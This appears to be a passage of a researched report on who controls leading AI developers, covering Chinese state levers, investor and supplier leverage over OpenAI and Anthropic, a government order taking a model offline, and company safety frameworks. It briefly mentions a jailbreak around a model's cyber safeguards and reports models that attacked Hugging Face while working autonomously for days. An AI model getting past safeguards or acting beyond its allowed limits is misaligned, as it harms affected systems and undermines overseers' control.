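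As one of three directors, Wu cannot win a vote alone, so his power depends on what other rights come with the share. The Financial Times reported that he has a say over business strategy. According to Sayari, which sells corporate-ownership data, golden shares can come with vetoes over strategic decisions and authority over content as well as board seats. ByteDance has not published the terms of its share, and there is no public record of Wu blocking anything.

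The seat is also at a lower level of the corporate structure than the foreign investors' seats. In 2023 an American lawmaker asked TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, whether the Party held a golden share in ByteDance. He replied that the Party had no voting rights there, Business Insider reported. That was true of the Cayman parent, but he did not mention the licence company. The share has no clear connection with ByteDance's AI work, since Yang and Goh (2021) describe the unit's licences as covering Douyin and Toutiao. A state fund holds a similar share in an Alibaba subsidiary, according to Sayari (2026).

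#### Party committees

The Company Law requires companies to let Communist Party members organize and to provide the conditions for it. The Party's constitution calls for a branch wherever three or more members work. In a state-owned company the Party committee leads, but in a private one it has no statutory right to decide business matters, so its influence depends on who sits on it and what other jobs they hold. Sayari names Zhang Fuping as both secretary of ByteDance's Party committee and the company's editor-in-chief, so a Party official is in charge of content without needing shares.

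The best-documented case is from 2018, when regulators ordered ByteDance to close Neihan Duanzi, a popular joke app, for vulgar content. Zhang Yiming apologized publicly and promised to strengthen the Party's work inside the company and to expand ByteDance's team of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000.

#### Registration of models and services

Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration to offer the public a generative AI service that can influence opinion. This lets officials delay or refuse a launch. At the end of that month, the first approvals allowed companies including ByteDance, Zhipu and MiniMax to open their chatbots to everyone. The rules apply only to services for the public in China, so a company can train a model without this approval.

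Regulators can also change the rules for a service that is already running. New rules on humanlike AI services took effect on July 15, 2026, and Doubao and Qwen both withdrew their custom agents that day, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. But the companies seem to have chosen how far to go. Yicai reported that users complained the withdrawal was indiscriminate and said the platforms could have checked users' identities or offered paid versions instead.

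#### Security and intelligence laws

The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organization and citizen to support the state's intelligence work and keep what they learn of it secret. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to hand over data that the police or state security bodies need for an investigation. On paper, officials could therefore demand a developer's user records and perhaps its models. No such demand on an AI developer has been publicly confirmed, but the secrecy requirement makes the lack of public cases weak evidence either way.

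#### Travel limits and the review of foreign deals

Chinese law lets the government stop citizens from leaving the country on national-security grounds. In early 2025, press reports based on unnamed sources said that some DeepSeek staff had to hand in their passports and that officials had advised AI executives against visiting the United States. The sale of Manus is a much fuller example, in which officials combined travel limits with their power to review foreign investment.

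Manus makes an AI agent that carries out research and other office work. Engineers in Beijing built the early versions at Butterfly Effect, a company founded in 2022. In May 2025 Manus raised $75 million in a round led by Benchmark, an American venture capital firm. It closed its Chinese offices in July and moved to Singapore without asking Chinese regulators, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Business Standard's *China orders Meta to unwind $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. In late December Meta bought it for more than $2 billion.

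The Chinese government took its time:

- In January 2026 the commerce ministry announced an investigation, days after the sale.
- In March officials summoned the two co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing and then barred them from leaving. Five unnamed sources told Reuters about the ban.
- In April the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, prohibited the foreign investment and told the parties to withdraw the deal.
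- By June Meta had cut all operational and data ties with Manus, reported Lee (2026), in *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*.
- On August 11 Manus announced that it was becoming independent again, and that some users might lose their data, according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

Officials claimed the power to cancel the deal on the narrow ground that Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology was still a Chinese company. Manus had been working to close that company but had not finished, according to Mint's *China Bans Meta’s Acquisition of Manus on National Security Grounds*. Carl Li, a partner at the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, wrote that a company's place of incorporation no longer settles the matter, and that the origin of its technology and the nationality of its founders may also count. On that view,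 closing the Beijing company might not have saved the sale.

In April some people doubted that the order would do much. A person briefed on the commission's thinking told the Financial Times that a completed deal is hard to undo, and that the order was mostly a warning to others and a bargaining chip before a summit between Trump and Xi, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. The summit passed, and the separation went ahead. Meta never publicly explained why it complied. The two founders' confinement to China was probably a strong reason, since Manus's value lay largely in its people.

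### Who is in command

Three accounts of how founders and the state divide power are plausible: founders command within limits the state sets, the state commands whenever it chooses, or the balance depends on the company and the issue.

The case that founders are in control is strongest on money, staff and technical direction. Liang dictated terms to some of China's largest companies. Zhang forbade a training method that ByteDance's competitors were using. Leadership changes at Qwen also support it. In early March 2026 Lin Junyang, who led Qwen's technical work, announced that he was leaving, soon after a reorganization of the team. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, accepted his resignation and took direct charge of the new division that includes Qwen. Outsiders know little about why Lin left, and accounts of the reorganization come mostly from unnamed employees. But nothing public suggests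 that any official chose who stayed or left, and the episode closely resembles Pichai's reorganization of Google DeepMind five months later.

The Manus case doesn't fit an account in which the state only sets limits, because founders could learn those limits and stay within them. Manus's founders spent half of 2025 moving their company abroad without any public objection, and the order to cancel its sale came four months after the sale. Ben Chester Cheong, quoted by Business Standard, expected Chinese companies to keep moving to Singapore but to face a higher bar. Nobody outside the government can say how high that bar is.

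The argument that the state commands whenever it chooses runs roughly as follows:

1. Officials can invoke national security against almost any decision of an AI company.
2. A founder has little prospect of defeating such an order in a Chinese court.
3. The founders, their families and most of their staff live in China.
4. So a founder decides only what officials leave to him.

Chip purchases are the best evidence for this argument. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering a chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Early in 2026 Reuters reported that officials were approving purchases of a better Nvidia chip, the H200, by particular companies, with conditions. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, though Nvidia's chief executive publicly expressed disappointment at the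 first. If the reports are accurate, officials were deciding what a company could use to train its models, which goes further than a ban on selling the company abroad.

Other evidence on chips is harder to interpret. DeepSeek gave Huawei, but not Nvidia or AMD, early access to V4, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have ordered several hundred thousand Huawei chips, according to 陳, who again relies on unnamed sources for the orders. Officials may have asked for this, but the companies also had good reason to do it unprompted, since American export controls could cut off their supply of Nvidia chips at any time.

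Almost any event fits the idea that the state commands when it chooses. Whether a founder gets his way or is overruled, the outcome can be explained as the state's choice. To be informative, the claim has to predict when officials will intervene and account for what they lose by doing so. Manus's founders left partly to get foreign capital, and every order like the one they received gives other founders a reason to leave sooner or start abroad.

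The record best fits the third account, and official intervention varies fairly clearly by issue. Officials have intervened when technology or people might leave the country, when a company offered a service to the Chinese public, and over foreign chips. There is little public evidence that they have intervened in fundraising, research methods or the choice of laboratory heads. In the cases on record, they mostly stopped companies from doing things. The commission made Meta give up Manus but is not known to have chosen its new owner. Prohibitions can still shape a company a great deal, as a ban on the best available chips would.

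Differences between companies are harder to establish. Zhipu has city governments among its shareholders, ByteDance has a state director in its licence company, and DeepSeek has a state fund with a small vote. The state owns more of Zhipu than of the other two, but no public dispute there has shown whether this gives it more say. Manus had no reported state shareholder and still lost its sale, so the size of a state holding looks like a poor guide to what officials can do.

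A record of public interventions also misses plans that founders dropped because they expected a refusal, and instructions that officials gave by telephone. The state has sometimes gone further with other companies than it is publicly known to have gone with AI developers. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, Alipay's owner, days after Jack Ma criticized them in a speech, and in January 2023 Ma gave up control of the company. Ant may be a special case because it was a financial business that worried the central bank. Digital Today reported that Liang Wenfeng has rarely appeared in public since his televised meeting with Xi in February 2025, and nobody outside DeepSeek knows whether that is his own preference.

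## Partners and governments that can obstruct without a vote

Chinese officials can cancel a company's sale without owning any of it, and outsiders have a similar power over American developers. Microsoft, Amazon and the federal government cannot appoint any directors of OpenAI or Anthropic, but each has been able to make some of their decisions very costly or impossible. This is a power to obstruct, which differs from control because the outsider can stop the developer from doing something but cannot make it do something.

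The test needs two qualifications. The right to demand what a developer has promised in a contract, such as a payment, is not control, because the developer chose to sign. And an outsider who can block something the developer badly needs can ask for something else in return for allowing it.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

By 2025 Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, largely in exchange for a share of future profits. The recapitalization needed Microsoft's agreement because it would turn those profit rights into shares. OpenAI was also short of time because, according to press reports, the Japanese investor SoftBank could cut its promised investment by billions of dollars if OpenAI did not finish restructuring by the end of the year.

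Microsoft could not force OpenAI to restructure, but it could refuse its consent, and it got favorable terms for agreeing. In the joint announcement of October 28, 2025, OpenAI committed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's Azure cloud services. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products would run to 2032, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods to 2030 at the latest. In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts.

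The same agreement changed who could settle whether OpenAI had built AGI. Until then OpenAI's board had decided this alone, which gave it the power to obstruct Microsoft, because a declaration would have cut Microsoft off from later technology. From October 2025 an independent panel of experts had to verify any declaration. OpenAI owed Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel did so, and Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. The panel could reject a premature declaration but could not make one itself. Microsoft could not force a declaration either and had no reason to want one.

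The panel seems to have mattered for only six months. Willison (2026), a software developer, points out that on February 27, 2026, the companies said the contract's definition of AGI and the process for establishing it had not changed. Two months later they amended the agreement so that OpenAI pays the revenue share through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Willison and The Decoder both take this to mean that the AGI clause is gone.

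The amendment also removed Microsoft's main remaining way to obstruct OpenAI. Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* both say that OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider and that Microsoft's license is no longer exclusive. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a revenue share.

Before the amendment, Amazon had said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips. Microsoft hinted at a dispute but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyzes the company. Microsoft probably settled partly because a lawsuit would have endangered its own large investment in OpenAI.

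| Period | What Microsoft could block | What it could not block |
|---|---|---|
| Until October 2025 | The recapitalization; sales of OpenAI's models to software developers through other clouds; new computing contracts that Microsoft was willing to take itself | The choice of chief executive; a declaration of AGI |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | Sales to software developers through other clouds | Computing contracts with other companies; a declaration of AGI that the panel had verified |
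| Since April 2026 | Nothing outright, though OpenAI's products go to Azure first | Sales through any cloud |

The published terms never let Microsoft decide what OpenAI trained or whether it released a model. OpenAI's products must go to Azure first unless they need features that Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support, so Microsoft might delay a launch elsewhere for a while by being slow to act. Its shares also let it block other shareholders from removing a director against the Foundation's wishes. But Microsoft's greatest recorded influence came from its offer to hire OpenAI's staff in November 2023, which did not depend on any of these rights.

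### Anthropic's suppliers

Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic through non-voting Class N shares. They also sell it computing power, sell its Claude models to their own customers and compete with it. Sostav's *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Amazon was to own 14.7% of Anthropic after its listing and Google 13.7%. Amazon also kept notes it could convert into stock, raising its stake to as much as 23.8%.

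Anthropic's agreements cap Amazon's ownership at 12% and Google's at 14.99%. But each company can waive its own cap, according to *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (Hindustan Times, 2026), Bloomberg's account of the October prospectus. The caps therefore do little to protect Anthropic, though a larger stake would not give either company more votes.

Sales are a more practical source of leverage. In 2025 Anthropic made 47% of its revenue, about $2.16 billion, through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). The platforms kept roughly 16 cents of each dollar. They were responsible for collecting 60% of the $909 million that Anthropic's customers owed at the end of the year. If Amazon stopped offering Claude, Anthropic could sell to the same customers directly, but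 they would have to open new accounts and might choose one of Amazon's own models instead. Anthropic warns investors that the cloud companies could favor their own models even while they continue to sell Claude.

The figures for computing power are larger. Press totals differ a great deal because they count different contracts: Reuters found at least $518 billion in the October prospectus, as 24 Chasa relays, while Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) arrived at roughly $800 billion. The prospectus itself gives these amounts, according to Hindustan Times:

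| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Google | At least $114.5 billion through 2033 |
| Amazon | $110 billion through 2036 |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion |
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion in equipment leases |
| SpaceX's AI business | Up to $120.5 billion |

The amended prospectus of November put all long-term purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, with about half due through 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The half due through 2030 averages more than $100 billion a year, while Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33 billion. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft their minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity. A long pause in training or a string of delayed releases would cut its income but not these bills, so the contracts push Anthropic toward growth without anyone at Amazon or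 Google asking for it. This pressure is weaker because Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to thezvi, enough to pay for a pause of some months.

No public record shows Amazon or Google withholding computing power to influence what Anthropic trains or releases. Anthropic says that demand for its models consistently exceeds the computing power it has, so a late delivery would hurt it at once. It also says that moving its work to another provider would be expensive and slow. But it uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, which limits what any one supplier can do to it. The suppliers also have a lot to lose. Cutting Anthropic off would damage Amazon's investment, which Amazon valued at about $74 billion in an April filing, Fortune (2026) reported.

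Elon Musk is a riskier supplier for Anthropic because he runs a rival laboratory and can settle most questions at SpaceX alone. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, reports that SpaceX's prospectus recorded a contract, which either side can cancel, under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity in two data-center clusters. Musk could therefore take away a large block of Anthropic's computing power at a bad time for the company. Doing so would cost SpaceX about $15 billion a year in revenue unless it found another tenant, and he still could not tell Anthropic what to do with its remaining computers.

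### The Pentagon's demand

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon argued that a private vendor should not dictate how the military uses technology it has acquired, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. This is a serious argument, since voters can remove a government but not a software supplier. But a supplier may normally decide what it sells, and the Pentagon could have bought from someone else.

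On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously reserved for foreign adversaries. He also barred defense contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defense. The ban would presumably have covered Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so Anthropic risked losing computing power and nearly half of its sales as well as its Pentagon contract.

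Days earlier, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies to supply what national defense requires. He wanted to compel Anthropic to provide its technology, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. That would have given the government control over one product, but Hegseth chose to exclude the company instead.

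Anthropic sued, and the courts have divided:

- On March 26 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the designation. The Pentagon was still using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran, according to a Washington Post report quoted in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*, so the military also depended on its supplier.
- On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims and called the designation "illegal and baseless". She found that officials had punished the company for criticizing them. The government conceded that no statute supported the ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW*. Her ruling left the government free to choose another vendor.
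- On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different rule, by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that the question turned "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

The September ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it on defense work. It does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government or stop contractors from dealing with the company on other business. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

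OpenAI, by contrast, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the February order. Sam Altman said the agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. OpenAI revised the wording days later after public criticism. According to press reports, xAI had accepted the "all lawful" standard for classified work shortly before OpenAI's announcement.

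Law professors Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg attribute part of this to company structure in *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). OpenAI's Foundation spends its money on charity, so OpenAI can present a defense contract as a way to fund good works. Anthropic exists mainly to develop AI safely, and its trust oversees that mission without taking profits, so its managers cannot justify a controversial contract in the same way.

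The timing weakens this explanation. Anthropic's trust did not have a majority of the board until April, about two months after the refusal. At OpenAI, the Foundation already appointed every director, and the directors were required to consider only the mission on safety questions. A simpler explanation is that Dario Amodei and Altman wanted different things and each had enough authority to get his way. Amodei was the public face of the refusal, Altman announced OpenAI's deal, and no public account describes a vote by Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's Foundation. Musk controlled xAI outright.

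### The order that took Fable 5 offline

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Three days later the government forced both models offline. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) traces the order to a warning from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, and had told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day.

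It is unclear whether Jassy expected an order to follow. He also told Bessent that he worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading model. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* suggests that Amazon was not the only company to complain. Still, Amazon had helped to stop a release despite being a shareholder without a vote.

June 12 went roughly as follows:

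1. Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, and failed.
2. At 1 p.m. they gave it 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to a source at the company cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).
3. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that required government approval before any foreign national could use either model, in the United States or abroad. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.
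4. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline for everyone.

The order formally restricted only foreigners, but Anthropic had no effective way to check its users' nationality, so it had to shut out Americans as well. When Amodei called Lutnick to point out this effect, Lutnick replied that it was the goal, according to a U.S. official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

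Fortune (2026) reported that Trump's adviser David Sacks said Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that other public models could find the same minor vulnerabilities without a jailbreak. Cybersecurity experts later told the administration in an open letter that other leading models had the same problem. The two sides disagree about how much Anthropic knew, but by both accounts it kept the models available until the order arrived.

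The order was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order stood "on very shaky legal ground" because Congress had not designed those powers for publicly available AI systems. Anthropic might eventually have won in court, but it would have lost customers in the meantime, and it complied and negotiated instead.

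During the negotiations, the government's power to block Anthropic's best model also gave it some power to direct changes to the model. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington with changes that it considered sufficient. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, and the National Security Agency disagreed, and Anthropic made further fixes. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, only after several agency heads had approved the result. For nearly three weeks, the government decided what Anthropic had to change in order to sell the model, though it never told the company to build anything.

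Trump and Lutnick decided for the government, and the heads of other agencies had to agree before the models could return. At Anthropic, Amodei took the calls, and his co-founder Tom Brown went through the models' behavior line by line with government specialists. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) says Brown reportedly took over the negotiations from Amodei, but a source told Axios that Amodei never stepped aside. Neither account mentions a decision by the board or the trust.

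That June, without waiting for an order, OpenAI complied with a government request to limit its new GPT-5.6 model at first to "a small group of trusted partners", though it said such oversight should not become the long-term default. After what had happened to Anthropic, it had good reason to treat the request as something close to an order.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, by contrast, gives the government no new way to stop a model. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with Trump on September 29, 2026. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. A company that broke its promises would risk the government's displeasure, which is a real threat after June, but the accord adds little to that threat.

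### Whether dependence overrides the charter

Who elects an AI developer's directors may seem unimportant when governments and partners can obstruct the company without a vote. The best evidence for this is the June order, a letter from the commerce secretary that took Fable 5 away from hundreds of millions of people. The model went offline within five hours, although nobody with formal control of Anthropic wanted to withdraw it. Similarly, OpenAI's Foundation could not complete its own restructuring in 2025 without agreeing to terms that Microsoft demanded for its consent.

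But developers have also refused to give in and accepted the consequences. Anthropic kept its two restrictions through seven months of pressure from the Pentagon, even though the original threat could have cut it off from its suppliers. OpenAI went ahead with Amazon over Microsoft's objections, and Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights soon afterwards. The main difference seems to be whether the developer had other customers and time to go to court. The Pentagon was one customer among many, and a court blocked the broadest part of its ban within a month, whereas the export order cut off every customer before any court could hear the case.

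Anthropic's refusal looks less costly now than it did in February. The Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, well under 1% of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026. The refusal is still good evidence that a developer will risk a great deal on principle, but weak evidence that it would keep refusing after losing its main product. In June, when its main product was at stake, Anthropic held out for less than a day.

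The people who control each company still chose among the options that outside pressure left them. Amodei could have accepted the Pentagon's terms, and neither Amazon nor Google had a vote to stop him. Outside pressure also does not reliably make a developer more careful. The Pentagon punished Anthropic for keeping two restrictions on its models, and less than four months later the Commerce Department took one of the company's models offline because it thought the safeguards were too weak.

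## Who decides to train, release or pause a model

A developer's own people usually decide whether to train a model further, release it or hold it back. Governments and business partners intervene only occasionally. Most leading American developers have written rules for these decisions, usually called a safety framework. A framework describes dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the developer must have before releasing a model with those capabilities or, in some cases, before continuing training. Release authority is the power to make these decisions under the framework.

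In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all paused work or held back a model for safety reasons. Executives or the companies themselves announced these decisions, and no public account shows a board, trust or committee ordering any of them. One of these bodies could still have been involved without the public knowing. Outsiders seem to have learned that OpenAI's safety committee had earlier requested delays only when its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court.

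### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

The latest published version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model with a "High" capability makes an existing danger significantly worse, and a model with a "Critical" one creates a new kind of danger. The decision to release a model takes five steps:

1. Staff test the model and send a report on its capabilities to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from different departments.
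2. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold.
3. If it has, staff describe the planned safeguards in a second report. The group recommends releasing the model, testing the safeguards further or adding more.
4. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision.
5. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision and demand reports, and the board can reverse it.

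Sam Altman has a lot of power in this process. He or his delegate appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who can decide any question alone on the group's behalf. Altman can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". A member who keeps advising against releases might not be reappointed.

The group still approves the descriptions of how each danger could arise and makes the final decision on whether a borderline model falls under the framework. Its recommendations are recorded, and employees can request a summary, with some limits for sensitive information. Altman's staff could therefore find out if he overruled the group.

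The committee's original job was to make recommendations. In September 2024 it became an independent oversight committee of the board under Kolter, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). The framework lets the board reverse a decision after management has made it, while the 2025 agreement with California's attorney general also calls for the committee to have a right of approval. It's hard to tell how often decisions reach the committee. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release. OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee, which leaves room for some to go to neither.

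Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit-law scholar at UCLA, told Stokel-Walker that it is very hard to know how well a company is governed when it doesn't have to publish much.

Changes to the framework follow the same route as releases. The advisory group makes a recommendation, the chief executive decides, and the board can reverse him. Altman can therefore change the rules that limit him unless the board objects. The framework also allows OpenAI to weaken a safeguard if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without one. To do so, OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

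OpenAI is less free to change a second document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is meant to satisfy California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. It covers disasters with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must document why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable, drawing on the advisory group's recommendations.

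The developers that apply their own safety rules also decide what those rules mean. In February 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex became the first OpenAI model to reach the High level for cybersecurity in the company's framework. Safety experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI had left out a required safeguard against misbehavior by the model itself. OpenAI replied that it needed this safeguard only if the model could also operate independently for long periods. The framework mentions long-range autonomy when it describes the danger, but its requirements for large-scale internal use include the safeguard without that condition. The experts' reading therefore seems closer to the text, though OpenAI's is possible, and nobody outside the company had the job of choosing between them. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July reportedly worked on their own for days, which would seem to meet even OpenAI's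 condition.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2023, implied that the company would temporarily stop training more powerful models if its safety procedures could not keep up. In the 2025 version, Anthropic promised that if a model needed safeguards that weren't ready, the company would promptly reduce the risk to an acceptable level until they were.

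Under that version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, jointly decided whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether to deploy it. Before acting on a decision to go ahead, they had to share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Jared Kaplan succeeded Sam McCandlish as the officer in October 2024. Both are among the seven co-founders who vote through Founder LLC, so the people with release authority have come from that group.

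On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. According to press reports, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The main argument for dropping the pledge is that a careful developer that stops alone lets less careful ones take the lead. This is reasonable if rivals would continue, but the change also frees Anthropic from its pledge in a close race, when developers are most tempted to cut corners.

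The rewrite added some oversight in exchange. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports on its models, which include its reasons for continuing to develop and deploy them. It can use a report to warn that the risk from the whole industry is too high even while it goes ahead itself. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI policy research institute, explains that the board and the trust must both approve when Anthropic's case for going ahead rests partly on marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds to what already exists, including other companies' models. For example, the executives would need both approvals to release a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous in isolation if their case was that a rival's model could already do the same harm.

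This is a better check than a promise that executives interpret for themselves, because it brings in trustees who don't run the company. It is also less predictable than a fixed pledge, which would have required a pause in this situation. Directors and trustees can approve the model if they accept the argument about rivals.

Anthropic amended the policy three more times that spring, according to the log that Anthropic (2026) keeps of its changes:

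- Version 3.1, on April 2, made clear that Anthropic may still pause development whenever it thinks a pause appropriate.
- Version 3.2, on April 29, let the trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. It also required regular briefings for the trust.
- Version 3.3, on May 26, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

It isn't clear who approved the February rewrite. Under the 2025 rules, the board had to approve changes after consulting the trust, but the log does not record a vote. The trust's directors did not have a board majority until April, so they could not have blocked the rewrite alone. Version 3.2 came 15 days after they gained that majority. The timing may be a coincidence, but it is the best public hint that the majority has given the trust more say in safety decisions.

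Who can change a threshold can matter as much as who judges whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic released Fable 5 two weeks after version 3.3 took effect. Nothing public suggests that the old wording would have stopped the release, but the timing gives outsiders a reason to want to know who approves amendments.

The judgments are also difficult. In February Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two executives have more power in practice when they must make a subjective judgment than when a test score settles the question.

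Anthropic has also mostly policed itself. In October 2024 it reported some small lapses, including completing some evaluations three days late. In response, it lengthened the evaluation interval from three months to six, which it said would prevent rushed testing. The extra time may well have improved the tests, but judging by the log, Anthropic didn't need anyone else's consent to extend a deadline it had set itself.

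### The other developers

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI-testing nonprofit METR, found in August 2025 that nine companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, had thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

Under the 2025 versions of Google's Frontier Safety Framework, Google can make a model that has reached a dangerous capability level generally available only after one of its own governance bodies accepts the case that the model is safe. One of these bodies is Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council. This arrangement is stronger than OpenAI's in one respect, because the council approves releases instead of only advising on them. But its members work for Google, under Sundar Pichai, so it probably can't resist him for long.

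Meta's 2025 framework leaves the decision to a leadership team, which can approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. Mark Zuckerberg outranks everyone who could be on that team. METR noted that xAI relied unusually heavily on numerical benchmarks. Someone still has to choose the test, set the passing score and decide what happens after a failure, even if using a number can make the decision look automatic. Elon Musk can make all of these choices at xAI.

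METR's list contains no Chinese developer, but it is more than a year old, and companies can have internal rules they do not publish. The best evidence of who decides at Chinese developers is actual decisions, such as Zhang Yiming's ban on distillation at ByteDance.

The OpenAI row below is based on the company's published framework, as modified by the California agreement. The other rows are based on each company's published rules and control structure. Entries marked with an asterisk are inferences from the control structure.

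| Developer | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule | Who is only told | Who may amend the framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or his delegate | The board; the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | Employees, on request | Chief executive, unless the board reverses him |
| Anthropic | Safety staff; outside reviewers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 rules) | The board*; the trust, by withholding approval in marginal-risk cases | The trust, in most other cases | The board, after consulting the trust (2025 rules) |
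| Google DeepMind | Safety staff | Google's internal governance bodies | Pichai*; Alphabet's board* | Government authorities, about some serious risks | Google's management* |
| Meta | Research and review teams | A leadership team | Zuckerberg* | Unclear | Meta's management* |
| xAI | Staff responsible for particular risks | Musk or his delegate* | Nobody inside the company* | Unclear | Musk* |
| Leading Chinese developers | Unclear | The founder or chief executive* | Regulators, for services to the Chinese public | Unclear | Unclear |

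### OpenAI's pauses and withheld release

OpenAI made at least five costly decisions between July and September 2026:

- In July, right after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped running its most advanced models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code and then reviewed the remaining work case by case.
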